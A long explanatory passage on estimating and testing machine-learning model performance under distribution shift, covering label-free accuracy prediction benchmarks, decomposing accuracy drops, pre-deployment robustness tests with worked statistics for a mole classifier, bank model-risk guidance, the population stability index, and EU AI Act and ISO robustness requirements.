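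If the photographs are otherwise alike, nothing in them reveals the drop. All three methods predict no change, because every weight is 1, the same share of photographs falls below the confidence threshold, and the networks agree as often as before. Monitoring the inputs, for instance with the population stability index, would not reveal the drop either.

Garg and colleagues prove that this limit is general. Unless the developer restricts which classifiers are possible, the old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine accuracy in the new setting only if some assumption about the change also determines how inputs relate to labels there. For example, two classifiers might differ only in their answer for the irregular moles. Anyone who could work out the accuracy of both would know which answer is usually right for those moles. Predicting accuracy for every possible classifier is therefore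 as hard as finding the best classifier.

Even two reasonable assumptions can give very different predictions from the same data. For example, the earlier classifier flags 80% of dangerous moles and 5% of harmless ones. Where one mole in five is dangerous, it flags 400 of 2,000 photographs, and 320 of those show dangerous moles. At a new clinic, it flags only 175 of 2,000. For simplicity, this example assumes that photographs differ only in whether the classifier flags them.

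| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stays the same | How dangerous and harmless moles look | How likely a flagged mole is to be dangerous |
| Dangerous moles among the 175 flagged | 80 | 140 |
| Predicted precision | 46% | 80% |
| Predicted accuracy | 94% | 94% |

The unlabelled photographs fit both predictions equally well, so the managers would have to label some of the flagged photographs or use what they know about their patients to decide which assumption is more plausible.

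### Ten methods on 29 data sets

Earlier tests of these methods mostly used different models and a narrow range of data. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on the same 1,444 trained models and 29 data sets. For each data set, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

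Four methods did relatively well overall. Two were ATC and the agreement method. Another, neighbourhood invariance, checks whether a model's answer stays the same when someone slightly alters the picture. The fourth, COTT, compares the labels a model predicts on new data with the true labels in the validation set. Averaging the published correlations over all the data sets gives 0.68 for ATC and 0.67 for agreement, so neither is clearly better. ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 data sets and agreement on 20. These are some of their results:

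| New data | ATC | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial blur, noise and similar changes | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pictures of cells from new laboratory batches | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wildlife pictures from cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tumour samples from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 |

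Most of the ten methods worked on artificially altered pictures, the kind earlier studies had used most. They did much worse on many natural changes, and worst on groups where a shortcut learned in training fails, as in the last two rows. For example, models trained on a collection where most blond people are women tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct answers. When Yu and colleagues predicted performance on single classes of pictures that had no such shortcut, the methods did not fail in this way, so the shortcut seems to cause the failure, not just the narrowness of the group.

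The agreement method can work even when models' confidences are badly calibrated, although an earlier theory of why agreement predicts accuracy required good calibration. Yu and colleagues found that calibration was much worse on the cell pictures than on a set of drawings, toys and other renderings of ImageNet objects, yet the method ranked models better on the cell pictures (0.98) than on the renderings (0.93). This comparison covers only two data sets.

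Predicted accuracies can be far from the true ones even when the rank correlation is high. If a method predicts 90%, 85% and 80% for three models whose true accuracies are 70%, 65% and 60%, the correlation is a perfect 1. A clinic could use those predictions to choose between the models, but it would plan for far too few mistakes. The two measures gave very different results on the tumour samples. Baek and colleagues predicted accuracy there to within 5.5 points on average, better than the other methods they tried, while the agreement method in ODP-Bench ranked a different collection of models roughly in reverse.

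### Newer methods and language models

Networks with similar training can make the same mistakes, so their agreement can even rise when they are wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes FRAP, a method that combines the specialised model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on very varied data. FRAP generally predicted performance better than the methods it was compared with. A foundation model might recognise a blond man where a narrowly trained network fails, but it has no information showing that the second clinic can't offer a check after three months.

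The patient population can also change at the same time as a fault appears in the data, such as a camera that starts saving blurred pictures. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses this combination and notes that most research on predicting performance has made strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

ODP-Bench includes only two language data sets, one for predicting a product review's rating and one for detecting toxic comments. ATC had correlations of 0.75 and 0.81 on them, and agreement had correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. Both tasks have a small, fixed set of possible answers, so these results don't show that the methods would work on a chatbot's long replies.

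Text can also lack information that determines the right answer. Suppose a language model sorts patients' messages by urgency, and one patient writes that a mole has started to itch. The message may be more urgent if the patient has had skin cancer, but the text doesn't mention the patient's history. At a clinic where many patients have had skin cancer, the same words would more often need a quick reply. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that established methods for language models account only for changes the models can detect in the text, and that unobserved variables can make an evaluation misleading. The paper derives a bound that accounts for these variables. With labels from the new setting, a team can also use the bound to infer how strong the variables' influence was.

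### Splitting a measured drop

Once a team has some labels from the new setting, it can estimate how much of a drop came from changed inputs and how much came from changes in the correct answers for the same inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper's method is meant for cases like this, where a team has enough new labels to score a model but too few to train another.

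The difficulty is that a team can compare answers only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared mix, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p and q are how common an input is in the old and new settings, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to:

pq / (p + q)

They then split the drop into three parts. In accuracies, with D for the old distribution and D′ for the new one, the split is:

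A_D − A_D′ = (A_D − A_M) + (A_M − A_M′) + (A_M′ − A_D′)

A_M is the accuracy on the shared mix with the old setting's answers, and A_M′ is the accuracy on that mix with the new setting's answers. The example below uses the mole classifier's scores of 88.9% at the first clinic and 84.3% at the second, along with invented figures for the shared mix.

| Part of the drop | In the example | Possible remedy |
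| --- | --- | --- |
| More inputs that were already difficult, A_D − A_M | 88.9 − 87.9 = 1.0 points | Retrain with more weight on those inputs |
| Different answers for the same inputs, A_M − A_M′ | 87.9 − 85.4 = 2.5 points | Label new data, or record more about each case |
| Inputs that were rare or absent before, A_M′ − A_D′ | 85.4 − 84.3 = 1.1 points | Collect and label more of those inputs |

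Cai and colleagues caution that the line between the two parts for changed inputs can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating them as similar in practice. The total can also hide a large drop in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis by searching for the subgroups with the largest losses, after an expert sets the minimum group size and loss that matter.

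### Changed answers in tabular data

Changed answers are the more common cause of large drops in tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded facts such as age, education and occupation. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied Cai and colleagues' method to census and traffic data. It examined 169 pairs of old and new settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changed answers accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. The table shows some of the paper's examples, with the R² of the line relating models' accuracy in the old setting to their accuracy in the new one.

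| Prediction and change of setting | Drop | Share from changed answers | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

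Liu and colleagues constructed the artificial change in the last row to study changed inputs, because changed inputs dominated in only one of their natural examples, the move from 2010 to 2017. Where changed answers dominated, accuracy in the old setting also poorly predicted which model would do best in the new one.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports the same pattern across 7,650 pairs of settings from three census data sets. In images, changed inputs are more common. A picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, and people label similar pictures consistently, whereas a table often lacks a fact that affects the outcome. Predicting the drop without labels is therefore more likely to work for photographs than for patient records, provided that specialists in the original and new settings apply the same standard.

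When a dataset omits a relevant variable, the correct answers for the same inputs can appear to change between settings. The income model was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a census variable on how well people speak English, the accuracies became 81.8% and 79.7%, and the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent change in answers came from a difference in English proficiency between the two populations, which the original data did not record. With that variable in the data, reweighting could in principle have predicted more of the remaining loss.

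Liu and colleagues also found that a small labelled sample from the new setting helps a great deal. If the second clinic labelled 400 photographs and the classifier got 82% of them right, the margin of error would be about 3.8 points. That would be enough to reject a label-free prediction of 90%, and it would give the clinic good reason to check whether its specialists label the same moles differently from those at the first clinic.

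## How teams test for robustness before deployment

A clinic that has labelled 400 new photographs knows roughly how accurate the classifier is on its own patients, but it still needs a rule for deciding whether that is accurate enough. It should write the rule down before anyone sees the score, because people who want to use a model can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. A careful test goes in this order:

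1. Name the setting of use, including the patients, the equipment and the period.
2. Split the data so that the held-out part differs from the training data in the way the new setting will.
3. Fix the measure, the tolerance and a minimum level of performance.
4. Score the finished model on the held-out part once.
5. Report the deviation with its interval.
6. Decide whether the model has passed.
7. Run the model silently, or on a small share of cases, before relying on it.

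### Holding out a time, a place or a group

Whether a team should split its data by patient, by clinic or by time depends on how the model will be used. If the first clinic wants to keep using the classifier on its own patients, it can train on older photographs and test on the newest. A team can also combine splits, for example by testing on the newest photographs from a clinic left out of training.

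When a team names the setting, it also decides what lies outside it. The draft third part of ISO's series on neural networks (ISO, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. That setting includes background noise and borrowed English words but not Austrian German. A test on Austrian German may still be useful to people considering using the system in Vienna.

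In *CFC26*, Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026) split data by both time and place. They build models that count salmon in underwater sonar videos, and fisheries managers use the counts to set harvest limits. Their 2022 data set tested models on unfamiliar rivers, but models that did well on it did worse in actual use. The drop was larger at places that differed more from the training river. The new version has 4,363 clips from 11 sites on nine river systems between Alaska and northern California. At each site, the training clips were recorded first, then the validation clips, then the test clips, with gaps in time between them.

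For each test site, Van Horn and colleagues trained separate models on all the sites, on all the other sites, and on that site alone. The table gives the sum of the counting errors in both directions of travel as a percentage of the true number of crossings.

| Test site | Trained on all sites | Test site left out | Trained on test site only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenai, right bank | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
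| Klamath | 5.4% | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| Nanaimo | 12.0% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| Mad | 33.3% | 80.0% | 33.3% |
| Eel | 80.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% |

Leaving Klamath out of training tripled the error there, so a test that included every river in training would have missed most of the problem. At Eel, the model did badly even with local training data, probably because the fish there are small and far from the sensor. The deviation at Eel was only 20 points, compared with 47 at Mad, but the model isn't fit for use at either river without a remedy. At Nanaimo, which has only 21 clips, data from other rivers helped much more than local data.

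These results come from single training runs without error bars, and some sites have very few fish. Dungeness has only eight fish tracks, so the rise in its error from 0% to 80% when the site is left out of training depends on a handful of animals. The good result on the right bank of the Kenai may also be weak evidence of how the model would perform on new rivers, because the model may have trained on sonar from elsewhere in the Kenai. The data set includes two other Kenai sites, and the paper calls the held-out unit a river in some places and a location in others.

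### Choosing the measure, the tolerance and the minimum

The measure should reflect the decision people will make with the model. Van Horn and colleagues compared two ways of sampling the training data. One gave better detection of fish in single frames (0.77 against 0.74 on the standard detection score) but a larger counting error (11% against 7%). Managers need the count, so the team chose the method with the lower detection score.

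A model can have a low counting error and still get the net count wrong. Fisheries managers mostly want the net number of fish going upstream, so a second measure compares the model's net count with the true one. It is negative when the model undercounts in the main direction of travel. At Chemainus, training on all the sites gave the lowest counting error of the three methods, 39%, but the worst result on the net measure, −1.0, which means the errors cancelled out all the net movement in the clips.

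Teams can base an error tolerance on the amount of error people already accept. Fisheries staff told Van Horn and colleagues that two human counters typically differ by about 10%, which corresponds to a range of −0.1 to 0.1 on the net measure. By that standard, based on the published figures, the model passes at eight of the 11 sites when it has trained on data from that site, but at only four when it has not.

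A team can also base its tolerance for a drop in accuracy on how many extra mistakes its staff can handle. A clinic that takes 1,000 photographs a month and has planned for 100 mistakes might be able to handle 50 more, which gives a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so the clinic should set a separate limit for any that are much worse than others. For example, a missed melanoma may be fatal, while an unnecessary referral uses up an appointment.

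To rule out a stable but useless model, the clinic might set the minimum accuracy at that of its present procedure, or at the level below which its specialists would have to recheck everything. Under the ISO draft, a team must set its thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. A team that can't do this at the start of the project may wait until development has produced a baseline, but not until the final test.

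### A worked decision

A clinic in a third town is deciding whether to adopt the mole classifier, which scored 90% on 2,000 validation photographs. It has set a tolerance of 5 points and labels 500 of its own photographs. The classifier gets 86% of them right, so the deviation is 4 points. The standard error of the deviation combines the uncertainty of both scores:

SE = √(0.90 × 0.10/2,000 + 0.86 × 0.14/500) = 1.69 points

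The 95% interval for the loss is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.69, or about 0.7 to 7.3 points. The classifier has not passed, because the true loss may well be more than 5 points, but it has not clearly failed either, because the true loss may also be close to 1 point. Even the larger drop in the second town, 5.7 points on 2,000 photographs, has an interval of 3.6 to 7.8 points, which also includes 5.

The clinic only needs to rule out a loss that is too large, so it could use a one-sided limit, which adds 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The upper limit is then 6.8 points, still above the tolerance.

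With an observed deviation of 4 points, the model cannot pass this test however many photographs the clinic in the third town labels. Even if the clinic labelled enough to remove all sampling error from the 86%, the validation score would still have a standard error of 0.67 points, and the upper limit would be 4 + 1.645 × 0.67 = 5.1 points. The developer would need more than about 2,440 validation photographs for the model to be able to pass. With 5,000, the third clinic would have to label about 6,350 of its own.

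This happens because the test compares two uncertain numbers. If the managers only care about how well the classifier will work for them, they can drop the comparison and ask whether its accuracy is at least 85%. The uncertainty of the validation score then no longer matters. For an observed accuracy p, the number of new cases needed is:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.645 / (p − 0.85))²

At 86%, this gives about 3,260 photographs. The same number applies if the managers treat the published 90% as a promise rather than an estimate, because losing at most 5 points from 90% means staying at or above 85%.

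However, 3,260 photographs are enough only if the classifier scores at least 86% on them. A classifier whose true accuracy is 86% will score lower about half the time, and will then fail even though it is good enough. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the clinic must replace 1.645 in the formula with 2.487. The table gives the approximate number of photographs needed for a minimum of 85%.

| Accuracy | Cases needed if the sample shows this accuracy | Cases for an 80% chance of passing if this is the true accuracy |
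| --- | --- | --- |
| 86% | 3,260 | 7,440 |
| 87% | 770 | 1,750 |
| 88% | 320 | 730 |
| 90% | 100 | 220 |

The number of labelled examples a test needs therefore depends mostly on how far the model's accuracy is above the minimum. A clinic that can label only 500 photographs can approve a classifier that is right 89% or 90% of the time, but usually not one that is right 86% of the time. It shouldn't lower the minimum because it can't label more photographs. It can instead limit the classifier's role, for instance to deciding which patients a specialist sees first, while the specialist still sees all of them.

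The interval allows only for chance in the two samples, not for any inflation of the 90% from choosing the best of many versions.

### Using the final set once

After an inconclusive result, the clinic might keep labeling another 100 photographs and checking the score until the classifier passes. With enough checks, a classifier slightly below the minimum will often pass by luck. The clinic should therefore fix the number of photographs in advance or use a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks.

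The same problem arises if the developer adjusts the classifier after seeing its mistakes on the 500 photographs, so the adjusted version needs a fresh test set. Some software makes developers less likely to look at test results early. In DataRobot, a commercial machine-learning product, users can compare a model's scores across several past periods but must unlock the final holdout to see its score, according to the documentation page *Stability*.

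A single overall score may also be too coarse for the decision. Under the ISO draft, a team tests each part of the setting against its own threshold. It also tests expected disturbances one at a time where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. For the mole classifier, that would mean testing on photographs taken with a new lamp, with a new camera, and with both. Each extra test needs its own large enough sample, or a good classifier may fail one by chance.

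### Silent running and limited release

In a silent run, the model processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its answers. Dutta and colleagues tested the second Epic sepsis model this way. A silent run can reveal faults that don't appear in a prepared test set, such as photographs that arrive late or that the clinic's software has compressed.

It can also supply the labels. Specialists at the third clinic keep judging every mole as before, which produces up to 1,000 labelled photographs a month at little extra cost. At that rate, the clinic would have the 3,260 it needs in a little over three months, although its patients may change if the run lasts much longer.

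A silent run can't show how doctors will react to the classifier's answers. To find out, the clinic could show doctors the answers for one patient in ten. But acting on the answers can distort the evidence about the classifier. If doctors stop sending moles to the laboratory whenever it returns "leave", nobody will find out about the melanomas it missed. The clinic should therefore send a random sample of those moles to a specialist.

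### Testing the assumptions about users

For a chatbot that gives medical advice, users' behaviour can matter as much as the model's answers. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should write down what a benchmark assumes about users and then test those assumptions in stages.

Their main example is a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and co-authors. When language models received complete case descriptions, they identified the right condition 95% of the time. When members of the public discussed the same kind of case with a model, the result was 34%, no better than for people without access to one. Raman and colleagues used data from the trial to change one condition at a time:

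| Condition | Correct | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors write the full case in one message | 95% | |
| Patients write the message themselves | 83% | −12 points |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% | −19 points |
| Patients make the final decision | 34% | −30 points |

The first 31 points are attributed to "task assumptions", which concern the conversations. A developer can check these by collecting some real conversations, then build a benchmark that resembles them. The other 30 points come from "outcome assumptions", which concern what people do afterwards. A benchmark made of conversations cannot test these, however realistic it is.

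In the proposed five-stage procedure, a team first compares the benchmark's stated assumptions with the planned use. It then collects data on the task assumptions, tests them, and improves the model where the loss is large. Next, it ranks the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and how little is known about them. Finally, it tests the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

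This order saves money because the early tests are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary. A chatbot whose score falls from 95% to 64% once patients write their own messages is not ready for a trial. Testing in stages can also show whether a tool that users like helps them do their work better. In another study that Raman and colleagues cite, health workers preferred notes written with a language model's help, but that help did not improve their decisions about which patients to test for diseases such as malaria.

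The split into 31 and 30 points is not exact, because each assumption's contribution can depend on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed, as Raman and colleagues note. The last 30 points are also a remainder, so they include the effects of any other differences between the trial and the earlier conditions, as well as the effect of patients ignoring good advice. The example covers one trial, and nobody has yet shown that the procedure leads to better decisions about deployment.

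To test task assumptions, Raman and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis that benchmark conversations and real ones follow the same distribution. With 20 real conversations, such a test may find no difference because the sample is small. As in the mole example, failing to find a large difference doesn't prove that the difference is small. Assuming that it does is a common mistake, so the team should estimate the size of the difference and give an interval.

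### Later samples and back-testing in banks

A bank's model for predicting whether borrowers will repay, built on loans from 2021 to 2023, may do well on other loans from those years but badly on loans from 2024 if interest rates or applicants have changed. Banks therefore distinguish out-of-sample tests, which use cases left out of development, from out-of-time tests, which use cases from a later period. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, the European Central Bank's guide to internal models requires both tests for machine-learning models.

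Back-testing compares earlier predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% risk of default. About 30 should default, with a standard error of 5.4 if the defaults are independent. If 45 default, the model probably underestimated the risk. But defaults are rarely independent, because a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the uncertainty is larger than 5.4.

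The current US guidance on model risk dates from 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the matching bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdraws guidance from as far back as 1997 on credit-scoring models.

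The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists out-of-sample and out-of-time testing as options for developers, and back-testing as one way to compare predictions with outcomes. It sets no error tolerance, but recommends that a bank consider adjusting or rebuilding a model when its errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds. The issuing agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

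The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly changing. They plan to request information on both, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA. Banks therefore have to choose their own procedures for testing chatbots, without even the list of recognised methods they have for conventional credit models.

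### The population stability index

A bank may have to wait a year or more to learn whether a new borrower defaults. In the meantime, it can check whether new applicants resemble those in the development data. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides applicants into groups, often by the model's score, and compares the share in each group:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

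Here q_j is the share of the development sample in group j, P_j is the share of the new sample, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero if the two shares are equal and positive otherwise. In this invented example, more applicants have low scores than before:

| Score | Development share | New share | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Low | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
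| Medium | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.128 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces this interpretation to a textbook by Lewis. The change in the example is small by this standard.

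Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they give a false alarm or miss a real change. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces a PSI of roughly:

(number of groups − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With ten groups and 100 applicants in each sample, this is 0.18. The index would exceed 0.25 in nearly one comparison in five, although the population is the same. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, chance produces only about 0.002, so even a PSI of 0.05 is clear evidence of a change. The index also becomes infinite if one of the groups is empty in one sample.

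Fixed cut-offs can still be useful. In a very large sample, a statistical test will detect changes too small to matter, and a cut-off on the size of the index keeps a bank from reacting to every one of them. The bank can first use the test to check whether a change is larger than chance would produce, then use the cut-off to check whether it is large enough to deserve attention.

The PSI measures change in the inputs or the scores, not whether the model has become less accurate. In the example, if applicants with a given score still default as often as before, the model's predicted risks remain right even though the mix of applicants has changed. If the mix stays the same but a recession doubles the default rate in every group, the PSI is zero and every prediction is too low. A high PSI is therefore a reason to examine the model, but teams still need to back-test it when the PSI is low.

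### What European law and the draft standard require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in health care, education and hiring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also limit the risk that the system's outputs bias its later learning.

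These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moves their start to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how to measure robustness or what level is acceptable. The EU leaves this to technical standards, and developers who follow the official ones can presume that their systems comply. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the existing and planned standards are too general, because they let developers choose the tests, metrics and thresholds. They compare two studies of neural networks for medical imaging. One tested a kidney cancer model on deliberately altered images, while the other trained a tuberculosis model on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones.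 Both teams had good reasons for their choice of test, but neither test would have revealed the kind of failure the other was designed to find.

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping a general standard for principles and terms and adding specific standards for each field, along with a public collection of recommended tests that developers could help update. This would help a clinic more than a single rule for all AI systems.

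The ISO draft appeared a few weeks after their criticism and addresses part of it. It gives a procedure for measuring how much performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions. A team must repeat the test during use, with newly collected data and the original thresholds, and more often for riskier systems. If a network continues to learn, the team must test each update on both old and new data. But the draft covers only neural networks, and it still lets the team choose the threshold. A developer could set a tolerance of 20 points in advance, though it would have to defend that choice in its documentation.

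The draft's rule for performance drops also does not account for sampling error. A system counts as robust if its measured drop is below the threshold, so the classifier in the third town passes with a drop of 4 points against a threshold of 5. If its true drop were 6 points, a sample of 500 photographs would still show a drop of less than 5 points more than a quarter of the time.
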